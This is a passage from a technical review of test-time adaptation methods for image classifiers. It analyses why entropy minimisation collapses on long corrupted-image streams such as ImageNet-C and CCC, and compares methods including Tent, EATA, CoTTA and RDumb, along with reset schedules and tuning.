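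The classes that merged tended to have similar features in the source model. Hoang and colleagues use the distance $D$ in their theorem to argue that closer classes are at higher risk of merging. But dividing the inequality by $D$ leaves only the ratio $d/D$, so for a given $\epsilon$ the relative drift is the same however far apart the classes are. Similarity can matter only by raising $\epsilon$, which is plausible, since a blurred horse is easier to mistake for a deer than for a truck. The correlation between similarity and merging makes the surviving classes partly predictable, but it doesn't establish that similarity causes the merging.

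### Large gradients from a few images

Niu and colleagues found that a group-normalised ResNet-50 adapted with Tent collapsed on Gaussian noise at severity 5 but not at severity 3. As the collapse began, the norm of the gradient (its overall length across all the adjustable weights) jumped, then fell to almost zero. The norm stayed within a stable range at severity 3. They took the jump as a sign that certain noisy images with large gradients disrupt adaptation.

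The jump in the gradient norm could equally be a symptom of collapse. If the gradients of 64 images have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about an eighth as long as each one. If all 64 push towards the same class, the average can be as long as a single image's gradient. The norm of a batch's gradient could therefore rise up to eightfold at the start of a collapse without any image having an unusual gradient. The norm later falls because the entropy of an almost certain prediction has almost no gradient.

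Niu and colleagues also dropped images with high entropy, which tend to include some of those with large gradients. They then added a sharpness-aware update, which favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. The table gives accuracies for the group-normalised ResNet-50 at severity 5, with images sorted by class.

| Adaptation | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Mean of 15 corruptions |
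|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 17.9% | 11.3% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Entropy minimisation | 3.2% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 24.6% |
| With high-entropy images removed | 34.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 31.7% |
| With the sharpness-aware update as well | 33.8% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 37.0% |

Removing uncertain images prevented the failure on Gaussian noise, but it did not help on fog and made results on glass blur worse. The filter is an imprecise test of the gradient explanation, because it removes uncertain images whose gradients are small and keeps confident ones whose gradients are large. Its success on noise shows that the removed images contributed to the failure there, but not that the size of their gradients was the reason.

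Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, should test more directly whether a few oversized gradients are the only cause of the collapse. Niu and colleagues tried it on the vision transformer with shot noise, the case in which Tent scored 1.4%. The model still collapsed with a loose cap on the norm. A cap ten times tighter prevented the collapse, but accuracy was hardly better than the source model's. If oversized gradients were the only cause, an intermediate cap should remove them and leave the useful updates alone. Such a cap may exist, since the researchers tested only two caps for each of two kinds of clipping. However, clipping normally acts on the gradient of a whole batch, so it can't single out the images responsible.

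### A bias already in the source model

The filter's failure on fog is easier to explain if the model is already biased before adaptation, as Nielen and colleagues found when it predicted "geyser" too often. An image confidently mislabeled "geyser" has low entropy, so it passes a filter designed to remove uncertain images. Of the proposed causes, this one has the most direct experimental support on a real network, because giving each predicted class equal weight made Tent much more accurate.

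But a biased start doesn't make collapse inevitable. Starting from the same network, the sharpness-aware update raised accuracy on fog from 2.4% to 49.3%, well above the source model's. Whether one class takes over depends partly on the form of the update, though the initial bias seems to determine which class it is.

CLIP is a harder case because corruption leaves its image embeddings close together. Adachi and colleagues measured only 6.0% accuracy on Gaussian noise at severity 5. On those images, their measure of how tightly the embeddings cluster rose to 0.855. If every pair of images were equally similar, this would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for clean images. The embeddings of the class descriptions stay fixed, so a small shift shared by all the image embeddings could give many images the same label. Adachi and colleagues warn that severe corruption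 can lead the model to assign every image to one class.

In this test, entropy minimisation alone reduced CLIP's mean accuracy at severity 5 from 23.1% to 0.22%, close to the 0.1% that predicting the same label for every image would score. On brightness, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 0.7%, so the collapse didn't require severe damage to the images. These runs trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in the image encoder, with a learning rate that suited a larger method containing several stabilising terms. The result shows how unstable entropy minimisation can be on its own, but it doesn't measure how ordinary Tent, with its own settings, would affect CLIP.

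Adachi and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards both confident labels and varied labels within a batch. This should prevent one class from dominating, but mean accuracy was still only 0.94%. They explain that each image's embedding can move to the description of some class regardless of what the image shows. A batch of 64 images could then get 64 different labels, nearly all of them wrong. Balanced predictions are therefore not necessarily accurate, although keeping them balanced helped the ResNet of Nielen and colleagues.

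### Memorised wrong labels

Chuah, Tennakoon and Bab-Hadiashar (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Minimization for Long-Sequence Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, blame the wrong pseudo-labels themselves. Researchers have found that, in ordinary training with incorrect labels, a network first learns patterns that hold across many examples and later fits the individual mistakes. Chuah and colleagues argue that the same happens during entropy minimisation, which would explain why accuracy rises before it falls.

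One experiment tested this by using the true labels to control which images Tent could learn from. Three copies of a ResNet-50 adapted to 50,000 ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, then to 50,000 with impulse noise and 50,000 with defocus blur. One copy learned only from images it classified correctly, another only from images it got wrong, and the third from both. Confidence stayed stable in the copy that learned from correct predictions. In the copy that learned from mistakes, confidence in wrong predictions grew steadily as accuracy fell. The copy that learned from both was in between, and it also eventually lost accuracy.

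This result appears to contradict a 2024 experiment by Press and colleagues, in which Tent improved accuracy by adapting only on images the model had initially misclassified. The results may differ because the two experiments selected images differently. Press and colleagues chose the images once, before adaptation, so some predictions could become correct during adaptation and then reinforce the right class. If Chuah and colleagues judged each image by the model's current prediction, as their description suggests, their second copy never adapted on predictions that had become correct. It also adapted for longer and through two changes of corruption.

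The experiment varies whether the labels are correct, so it provides stronger evidence than recording confidence over time. However, images that a network gets right tend to be easier, so the copies also differed in how difficult their images were. Training two copies on the same images, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels, would separate the effect of label correctness from that of image difficulty.

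The experiment doesn't show that the network "memorised" anything. Entropy minimisation can be expected to make a network more confident in its wrong answers even if it retains nothing about individual images. To demonstrate memorisation, an experiment would have to show that the network is more confident in its mistakes on images it has adapted to than on comparable images it hasn't seen.

Chuah and colleagues also found that learning from correct predictions mostly changed the scales and shifts in the early blocks of the ResNet, while learning from wrong ones mostly changed those near the output. They then froze the last block and ran Tent through all the corruptions without a reset. With 50,000 images per corruption, freezing raised accuracy from 5.5% to 29.1%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. With 5,000 images per corruption, it made almost no difference (37.4% against 37.6%).

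That pattern suggests that the damage in the late layers builds up gradually. Freezing those layers tests where the damage occurs, but it doesn't identify the kind of damage. Freezing any block also leaves Tent with fewer weights to alter, so we would need a comparison with a frozen early block to show that the location matters.

### Correlated features and images from outside the task

*Adapt in the Wild* reports that as the model collapses, the features inside the network become highly correlated with one another and biased towards particular classes. If all the features rise and fall together, the network in effect describes each image by a single number, which leaves little to distinguish a frog from a ship. Like the gradient spike, this correlation could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, because images whose predictions are all moving towards one class will come to have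 similar features whatever started the movement. The paper also adds a penalty on correlation to the training objective, which comes closer to testing whether correlation causes the collapse.

All of these explanations rest on the assumption that each test image belongs to one of the model's classes, but a camera may also record things that the classifier has no label for. Given a photograph of a face, a CIFAR-10 network still assigns one of its ten animal and vehicle labels, so any pseudo-label it produces is wrong. SoTTA, published in 2023, is a method for streams that include such images. Adding them on purpose is an intervention, since the experimenter decides how many there are. If the network gives most of them the same label, they create the excess of one class that the loop requires, and could start it even if the camera's pictures were perfectly sharp.

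## What happens when the corruption keeps changing for a long time?

A short test can miss mistakes that build up slowly. The usual test for a changing environment runs through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another at severity 5, which gives 750,000 images, or about 11,700 updates in batches of 64. In 2023, Press and colleagues showed that this is too short to tell stable methods from failing ones. On a ResNet-50, ETA seemed steady over such streams, averaging 43.8% accuracy, but it averaged about 1% on some streams ten times as long. CoTTA was losing accuracy when the images ran out, so the test couldn't show whether it would level off above the source model or drop below it.

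The joined stream also gets harder or easier whenever the corruption changes, which makes a slow decline in accuracy hard to see. Every change is abrupt, whereas dusk, rain and dust on a lens arrive gradually.

### Continually Changing Corruptions

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to fix all three problems. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates. Every image gets two ImageNet-C corruptions, applied one after the other, each at a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, the benchmark repeatedly either weakens the blur or strengthens the noise by one step until the blur is gone. Then a third corruption gradually replaces the noise.

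CCC moves from one corruption to the next through the sequence of severities that keeps the source model's accuracy closest to a target. To find this sequence, Press and colleagues applied every pair of corruptions, at every combination of severities, to 5,000 photographs and classified the results with an unadapted ResNet-50. There are 210 ordered pairs and 21 severities for each corruption in a pair, so this took about 463 million images.

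The target accuracy is 34% for the easy level, 17% for medium and 2% for hard. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three step lengths (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images) and three random orders of the corruptions, for 27 runs in all. A medium transition takes 34 steps on average, so a medium run with 2,000 images per step includes about 110 transitions.

CCC takes its photographs from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so each one appears about 150 times in a run, with a different random crop and usually a different corruption. CCC is therefore a good test of whether a model stays accurate over a long run of changing corruptions, but a poor test of how well it would handle new scenes.

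The table gives ResNet-50's mean accuracy. RDumb is ETA with a regular reset to the source weights.

| Method | 15 corruptions end to end | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN-adapt | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
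| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Three other published methods (RPL, SLR and CPL) also had lower average accuracy than the source model at every level. SLR has an extra loss that pushes it to predict all classes equally often, which should discourage collapse. On the easy level, its accuracy varied widely across nine runs, averaging 22.2% with a standard deviation of 18.4 points.

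BN-adapt, the simplest method in the table, beat every published method except EATA at all three levels of CCC. It keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so processing seven million images does not make it less accurate on later ones. Any difference between its early and late accuracy must come from the images themselves. CCC suits BN-adapt because classes arrive in random order and nearly all batches contain a single mixture of corruptions. A stream sorted by class would be much harder for it.

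CCC has no run with 7.5 million images of one unchanging corruption, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the changes in corruption. ETA starts to lose accuracy after about 200 updates on a single corruption, so the length of the run probably causes some of the loss.

### Why CoTTA failed

CoTTA's result is the most surprising in the table. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed it for streams that keep changing, and claimed that it made long-term adaptation possible. It uses two copies of the source network, called the student and the teacher, and repeats four steps for each batch:

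1. The teacher predicts the labels, and these predictions are the method's output. For images on which the source model has low confidence, the training targets in the next step are the teacher's average predictions over several randomly altered copies.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards those targets. Unlike in Tent, all the weights can change.
3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$.
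4. A random 0.1% of the student's weights return to their source values.

The third step is a moving average,

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 0.999. Averaged weights often give more accurate predictions than the latest ones, so the student should learn from fewer mistakes. But the source weights' direct share of the teacher is $\alpha^n$ after $n$ updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is mostly an average of past students, all of which learned from earlier versions of the teacher.

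In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loop causes the decline. Using CoTTA's training loss without its random restoration, they compared a moving teacher with one that kept the source weights. Over a single pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions, the student reached 27.3% accuracy with the moving teacher and 28.8% with the fixed one. Over 20 passes, it averaged 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, compared with 18.0% for the source model. With the moving teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass. On CCC, the student reached 1.6% with the moving teacher and 27.2% with the fixed one.

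The two versions differed only in the teacher's updates, so this is strong evidence that the moving average lets errors accumulate. Slowing the average doesn't solve the problem. With $\alpha$ at 0.9999, full CoTTA beat the fixed-teacher version over 20 passes of ImageNet-C but fell well below it when Sójka and colleagues extended the stream to 100 passes.

### Resetting every 1,000 steps

CoTTA randomly restores each weight to its source value once every 1,000 steps on average. RDumb resets just as often, but it restores all the adapted weights at once. This difference in timing may matter a great deal. When CoTTA restores one weight in a thousand, the rest keep their changes and the teacher isn't reset, so the next updates can pull the restored weight back towards the damaged state. A full reset avoids this because it removes all the changes together. The two methods also differ in their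 losses, learning rates and adjustable weights, so the table can't isolate the effect of timing.

Press and colleagues chose how often RDumb resets without using CCC. They joined the four corruptions reserved for tuning, all at severity 5, into a stream and repeated them until it had 750,000 images. They did this for every possible order of the four. ETA's average accuracy rose from 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps to 44.4% with 250, 46.0% with 500 and 46.7% with 1,000, then fell slightly to 46.5% with 1,500 and 46.4% with 2,000. They then used 1,000 steps (64,000 images) for every network and stream.

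The method works because ETA gains accuracy quickly and loses it slowly. A rough model shows the trade-off. Suppose each restart costs a total of $A$ (points of accuracy lost, summed over the steps it takes to recover) and that accuracy then declines by $d$ points per step. With a reset every $T$ steps, the average loss compared with peak accuracy is

$$\frac{A}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

which is smallest at $T=\sqrt{2A/d}$. Fitting this to the accuracies measured at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps gives $A \approx 1{,}130$, $d \approx 0.0017$ and a best interval of about 1,140 steps. The model then predicts 44.0% at 250 steps and 46.6% at 1,500, close to the measured 44.4% and 46.5%. (It fails at 125 steps, where ETA hasn't finished recovering before the next reset.) The curve is flat near its peak, so an interval of 2,000 costs only 0.3 points here. But the best interval depends on how fast a network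 recovers and declines, and a stream that did damage ten times as fast would need resets about three times as often.

Resetting on a fixed schedule also discards useful changes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each RDumb reset on the hard level of CCC. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by 4.3. After a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best. Because only 40% of resets caused a drop, recovery takes up about 9% of all steps. Lim and colleagues' figure of a fifth would be true only if every reset caused one. The immediate drops are their reason for proposing resets triggered by signs of collapse instead of at fixed intervals. However, even badly timed resets were far better than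 none. The same method averaged 9.8% accuracy on this level with resets and 0.3% without them.

Lim and colleagues also tested streams on which each corruption lasts for a random length of time. On the hard level, RDumb's reset schedule had raised the accuracy of ROID, a method that keeps blending source weights into the adapted model, from 9.6% to 14.0%. With random durations, the same schedule lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%. They blame the drop on the schedule being fixed. But without resets, ROID was already much more accurate on the random streams, so it may have needed them less.

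### Transformers

EATA is the only published weight-updating method that was more accurate than the source model throughout the ResNet-50 table. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it beat the source model on the 15 joined corruptions (44.4% to 40.1%) but lost to it on the medium level of CCC. Press and colleagues also tested two newer transformers, MaxViT and Swin.

| Network | CCC level | Source model | EATA | RDumb |
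|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | medium | 42.0% | 38.5% | 50.2% |
| MaxViT | medium | 45.1% | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Swin | medium | 33.2% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | hard | 22.0% | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| MaxViT | hard | 22.0% | 15.4% | 22.0% |
| Swin | hard | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

RDumb was also 1.3 points less accurate than the source model in one case, Swin on the hard level. That counts as a collapse by Press and colleagues' definition, although they conclude that RDumb avoids collapse. The difference is small, and they don't report the spread between runs for this table. Still, a reset only limits how long damage can build up. If a network loses accuracy within the first 1,000 steps and again after each reset, its average accuracy can stay below the source model's indefinitely.

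RDumb's lead over EATA also depends on the difficulty level. Press and colleagues report that RDumb did better on seven of nine networks, which is true on the medium level. On the hard level, EATA did better on four of the nine, namely Swin and three convolutional networks trained with extra image augmentation.

Strengthening EATA's penalty for moving away from the source weights made ViT-B/16 less accurate. On the medium level, accuracy fell from 38.5% at the usual strength of 2,000 to 27.8% at 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000. A stronger pull towards the source weights should instead bring accuracy closer to the source model's 42.0%. The updates may have overshot. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the penalty multiplies a weight's distance from its source value by $1 - 2\eta\lambda\omega$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.00025$ and $\lambda = 4{,}000$, that factor is below −1 for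 any weight whose importance $\omega$ exceeds 1, so the weight would overshoot its source value and end up further away at every step. Press and colleagues don't report the importance values needed to confirm this.

### Later results on long streams

Lim and colleagues provide the best check on the 2023 results because they reran the older methods in a different code base. *Revisiting Entropy Minimization for Long-Sequence Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists results for almost the same methods on CCC, but Chuah and colleagues copied those figures from the official benchmark, so the match with the 2023 paper does not confirm its results. The next table compares the two sets of ResNet-50 runs.

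| Method | Medium, 2023 | Medium, 2026 | Hard, 2023 | Hard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.3% | 16.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| ETA | 1.1% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 35.4% | 39.2% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| RDumb | 38.9% | 39.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

RDumb's figures agree to within half a point, as do its figures for ViT-B/16, where Lim and colleagues measured 50.5% on medium and 23.3% on hard. CoTTA was again much less accurate than the source model on the medium level. The results for ETA and EATA changed most. ETA's average accuracy on the medium level in 2026 was slightly higher than the source model's, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across runs, so the point at which it fails evidently varies. EATA went from well above the source model on the hard level to below it.

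The two EATA implementations may differ in how they estimate the importance of each weight. Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead of the clean images used by the official code, which they argued a deployed method shouldn't need. They also found that reducing the penalty from 2,000 to 100 cut EATA's accuracy on the hard level from 8.7% to 3.8%, so its success there already depended on the penalty setting. Neither paper tests why the results disagree, but the 2023 finding that EATA survives CCC with a ResNet-50 now seems reliable only for the easy and medium levels.

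By 2026, the claim that all but one method collapse was also out of date. ROID stayed more accurate than the source ResNet-50 at every difficulty level without any full resets, scoring 49.9% on easy, 40.5% on medium and 12.5% on hard. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues designed from their two-class model, did too, though its 22.6% on medium is lower than the 27.9% that BN-adapt scored in 2023.

Some recent papers use the name CCC for much shorter streams. *RDumb++* (2026) uses a million images per run. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* uses 50,000, fewer than the joined ImageNet-C stream that CCC was meant to replace. At 2,000 images per step, 50,000 images cover only 25 steps, less than one average transition on the medium level. These medium excerpts are also easier, since the source ResNet-50 got 25.7% of images right instead of about 17%. With batches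 of 64, such a run has 781 updates, so a method that resets every 1,000 updates would never reset. Results on these excerpts are therefore weak evidence about long-term stability.

### Why CIFAR-10-C streams fail less often

On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, Tent did not collapse over 100 million images, 13 times the length of a CCC run. Press and colleagues also tried a long stream with gradually changing severity, but they report only that Tent didn't fall to chance level, which is a weaker result.

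In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha likewise found no collapse when they ran Tent, BN-adapt and EATA for 256 batches without a reset. The stream cycled through six severity-5 corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches in between. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% the first time to 76.37% the second on noise, and from 86.52% to 86.67% on blur. BN-adapt scored the same both times, as it would if the images were the same.

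This test is far too short to rule out a slow decline, since 256 updates on ImageNet-C would barely take ETA past its peak. EATA's stability is even weaker evidence, because the settings in this study had almost stopped it from adapting. The 100-million-image run is much stronger evidence and needs an explanation.

CIFAR-10-C differs from ImageNet-C in number of classes, image size, the networks people use and the accuracy of those networks. Chuah and colleagues' results help narrow down which of these differences matter. They ran each method through all 15 corruptions at severity 5 without resetting it, and the table shows their error rates converted to accuracy.

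| Test images | Source model | BN-adapt | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6% | 64.6% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet-C, 5,000 per corruption | 18.0% | 31.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-C, 50,000 per corruption | 18.0% | 31.5% | 8.7% |

The two ImageNet-C rows use the same network and the same corruptions, so the number of images explains why one shows a gain of 19 points and the other a loss of 9. Length can't explain the difference between the CIFAR rows, because both sets have 10,000 images per corruption. Chuah and colleagues also used the same batch size, optimiser and learning rate for both, yet Tent lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100-C within about 750 updates. Small images don't prevent the loss, since CIFAR-100-C images are also 32 by 32 pixels. The source model's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two sets either, as it differs by only three points.

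Accuracy after the normalisation statistics change is a better candidate, since Tent's first predictions are the same as BN-adapt's. Tent's starting error rate is about 20% on CIFAR-10-C and 35% on CIFAR-100-C. The low starting error on CIFAR-10-C fits with Press and colleagues seeing few predictions change there. But on ImageNet-C the starting error is 69%, and Tent was still more accurate than the source model after 1,170 updates. Chuah and colleagues used a different optimiser and a lower learning rate for ImageNet, which may have delayed Tent's loss of accuracy.

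The number of classes could also matter, because more classes leave more ways to confuse similar ones, but the evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues cycled 20 times through four kinds of picture, such as sketches and paintings, in a set with 109 classes. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first cycle to 34.2% on the last, close to the source model's 32.5%. On four severe ImageNet-C corruptions with 1,000 classes, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.8% over 20 cycles, even though the source model got only 3.1% right. So neither many classes nor a very inaccurate source model is enough to cause a failure on a stream of that length.

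Some methods can fail on CIFAR-10-C too. RoTTA was far less accurate than the source model when Hoang and colleagues grouped the images by class. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA through CIFAR-10-C 20 times and report that updating the teacher model faster helped at first but tended to end in collapse.

None of these experiments changes the number of classes while keeping the images and the network the same. CIFAR-100 would allow this comparison because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories. One could add up the network's probabilities within each category, use Tent to minimise the entropy of the 20 totals, and see whether the network still fails within 750 updates on the same corrupted images.

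## How much depends on the source model and on tuning?

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and it may have delayed Tent's decline on ImageNet-C in the tests by Chuah and colleagues. A user has to choose this rate and the number of updates per batch, usually without labelled test images to compare the options. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much these two choices matter in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, as part of their TTAB benchmark.

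They adapted a ResNet-26 to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, using five learning rates and one to five updates per batch. Across the 25 combinations, Tent's accuracy ranged from 73.7% down to 14.5%. They also ran SHOT, a 2020 method that updates the whole feature extractor to make each prediction more confident while keeping the predictions overall spread across the classes. SHOT's accuracy ranged from 74.1% down to 9.7%, about the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

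How many of these results are regressions depends on the source model's accuracy on the same noisy images, which the paper doesn't report. The benchmark's source model averaged 55.7% over all 15 corruptions, but noise is usually harder than average. A second ResNet-26 in the paper, with group normalisation, scored 43.9% on Gaussian noise and 69.1% on average. If the benchmark's source model had a similar gap, it scored about 30% on Gaussian noise. Five of Tent's combinations and ten of SHOT's fell below 30%, while nine of Tent's and fourteen of SHOT's fell below 55.7%.

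### Learning rate times updates

In Tent's 25 results, combinations with the same product of learning rate and updates per batch have nearly the same accuracy, a pattern the paper doesn't mention.

| Product | Smaller, more frequent updates | Larger, less frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 × 2: 69.6% | 0.001 × 1: 69.6% |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 × 4: 72.0% | 0.001 × 2: 72.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.001 × 5: 73.7% | 0.005 × 1: 73.3% |
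| 0.01 | 0.005 × 2: 69.8% | 0.01 × 1: 66.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.005 × 4: 63.5% | 0.01 × 2: 62.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 × 5: 30.5% | 0.05 × 1: 26.7% |

The product is a rough measure of how far the weights can move on each batch. Accuracy rises until the product reaches about 0.005 and then falls, much as ETA's accuracy rises and falls over a long run. Tent's accuracy was more than 40 points lower when the product was ten times the best value.

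SHOT's accuracy peaks when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per batch is about 0.001, a fifth of the best value for Tent. With a learning rate of 0.005 and one update per batch, Tent scored 73.3% and SHOT 57.8%, so a good setting for one method can be a poor one for another. At high learning rates, SHOT also did worse with one large update than with several small ones.

The exact point at which SHOT starts to fail is uncertain, though. On Gaussian noise, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one update per batch, SHOT reached 25.3% in the grid but 61.1% in another run in the same paper. Some other setting presumably differed between the two runs.

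### Why labels don't settle the choice

If the difficulty were only a lack of labels, an experimenter who had them could fix it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting the true labels decide how far to adapt on each batch:

1. Start with the model that the previous batch left behind.
2. Make up to 50 updates on the current batch, keeping a copy of the model after each one.
3. Use the labels to pick the copy with the highest accuracy on this batch. The starting model is also a candidate.
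4. Pass the chosen model on to the next batch.

With SHOT on Gaussian noise, accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. The procedure also failed with Tent and NOTE. Yet the chosen model was always at least as accurate on its own batch as the model it started from.

The best model for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next. Suppose a model gets 45 of the 64 images in a batch right after two updates and 46 after forty. Selecting by accuracy on the labels picks the second copy for a gain of 1.6 percentage points, although it has made twenty times as many updates. The next batch starts from that copy, and every later candidate comes from it through further updates without labels, so the source model can no longer be selected.

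A better rule would also count the effect on later batches, but nobody knows that effect when making the choice. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured each method's potential in two other ways. One restores the source weights after every batch, so a choice can't affect later images. The other carries changes forward and searches for the best combination of learning rate and number of updates. Both use the test labels, so their accuracies are higher than a user should expect.

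### Methods that lose despite tuning

The next table gives TTAB's accuracies at severity 5, converted from error rates. Except where noted, the methods that update weights carried their changes forward. MEMO adjusts the network so that its predictions for several altered copies of an image are confident and agree. It is meant to restore the source weights after each adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
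|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.7% | 31.3% | 17.6% |
| BN-adapt | 72.5% | 43.5% | 27.7% |
| Tent | 78.3% | 50.1% | 38.1% |
| SHOT | 79.0% | 53.2% | 37.6% |
| T3A | 59.7% | 32.4% | 16.9% |
| CoTTA | 57.5% | 21.9% | 5.6% |
| MEMO, weights restored | 61.9% | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| MEMO, changes carried forward | 14.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

Tent and SHOT beat the source model by wide margins on all three benchmarks, so tuning can make them work on ordinary corrupted images. But CoTTA did worse than the source model on two of the three, and MEMO failed on all of them when it kept its changes from one image to the next.

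CoTTA's 5.6% on ImageNet-C is probably not its best possible result. Press and colleagues measured 34.0% for CoTTA with the same type of network, a ResNet-50, on a stream of all 15 corruptions. Zhao and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum for every method, and their search, which used labels, covered only the learning rate and the number of updates. It may not have included a setting that suited CoTTA.

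Some drops in accuracy seem to have little to do with tuning. On a CIFAR-10-C stream in which images of the same class arrive close together, Tent scored 20.4% and the source model 55.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newer photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes with no corruption added, the source model scored 87.2%, Tent 82.1% and BN-adapt 81.0%. BN-adapt has no learning rate, so a poorly chosen one can't explain its 6.2-point drop, which is several times larger than the drop on mild brightness in the 2026 grid.

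### Better source models, smaller gains

Zhao and colleagues saved copies of a ResNet-26 at many points in its original training and adapted each one. Copies that were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. This held for BN-adapt, Tent, SHOT and T3A. They conclude that adaptation is more effective on better models.

The correlation between accuracy before and after adaptation doesn't show that the quality of the source model affects the gain, because accuracy after adaptation is the accuracy before it plus the gain. If adaptation added exactly 20 points to every copy, the correlation would be perfect even though the source model's quality had no effect on the gain. SHOT's results on weak copies are better evidence, because it sometimes lowered their accuracy.

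Another experiment in the paper suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues trained networks under five augmentation settings. Augmentation alters the training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes. The settings were no augmentation, random crops and flips, MixUp (which blends pairs of images), AugMix (which blends several altered versions of one image) and PixMix (which blends in patterned pictures such as fractals). AugMix and PixMix made the source models more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, but adaptation then improved accuracy only a little. Adaptation helped much more when networks were trained without augmentation or with only crops and flips. The pattern was the same for a WideResNet-40-2 and for CCT, a small transformer.

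The paper describes good augmentation practice as potentially bad for test-time adaptation, which could mislead someone choosing how to train a network. The fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks still had the highest accuracy after adaptation. As a hypothetical example, a network that goes from 75% to 82% gains much less than one that goes from 55% to 78%, but it is the better choice.

When the gain from adaptation is smaller, the accuracy lost to noisy batch statistics is more likely to outweigh it, as on the mild corruptions in the 2026 grid. The augmentation experiment reports averages over all corruption types at severity 5, so it can't show how often adaptation lowers accuracy for this reason.

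Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (first released in 2021), reported that adaptation, once tuned, improved robust models too. This is compatible with the TTAB result because they tested whether robust models gain at all, whereas TTAB compared the size of the gain between training methods, on small networks. TTAB also chose its settings using the labels of the test images themselves. Rusak and colleagues found the best settings on ImageNet-C and then used them on other benchmarks, according to *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024).

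### Good features with a biased classifier

A source model can extract useful features and still have a poor final classifier. Zhao and colleagues built such a model by freezing a well-trained feature extractor and training only the last layer, using data in which some classes were far more common than others. They tested the model on CIFAR-10-C images with various mixes of classes.

When the test images had the same class mix as the training data, the source model's accuracy was 87.4%, Tent's was 93.0% and SHOT's was 94.6%. When all classes were equally common, the source model's accuracy was 23.9%. BN-adapt lowered it to 19.3% and Tent lowered it to 19.9%, while SHOT raised it to 32.6%. Tent's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from replacing the normalisation statistics, with entropy minimisation recovering only a little of it.

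According to the paper, no method gained more than marginally on the three test sets whose class mix differed from the training data. This is inconsistent with its own results, in which SHOT gained 8.7 points on the evenly mixed set and 7.8 on another. SHOT is the method that rewards varied predictions, which should counteract a classifier's tendency to favour a few classes. The same reward could lower accuracy on a stream that contains only a few classes.

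### Choosing settings without labels

In use, a method's settings have to come from somewhere other than the test labels. Cygert and colleagues compared five rules for choosing them:

- **Source accuracy:** after adaptation, test each candidate model on labelled images from the original dataset, and keep the most accurate.
- **Another benchmark:** use the settings that did best on a different dataset that has labels.
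- **Entropy:** keep the settings that give the lowest average entropy.
- **Consistency:** keep the settings whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered.
- **Neighbourhood density:** keep the settings that place images in the densest groups in feature space.

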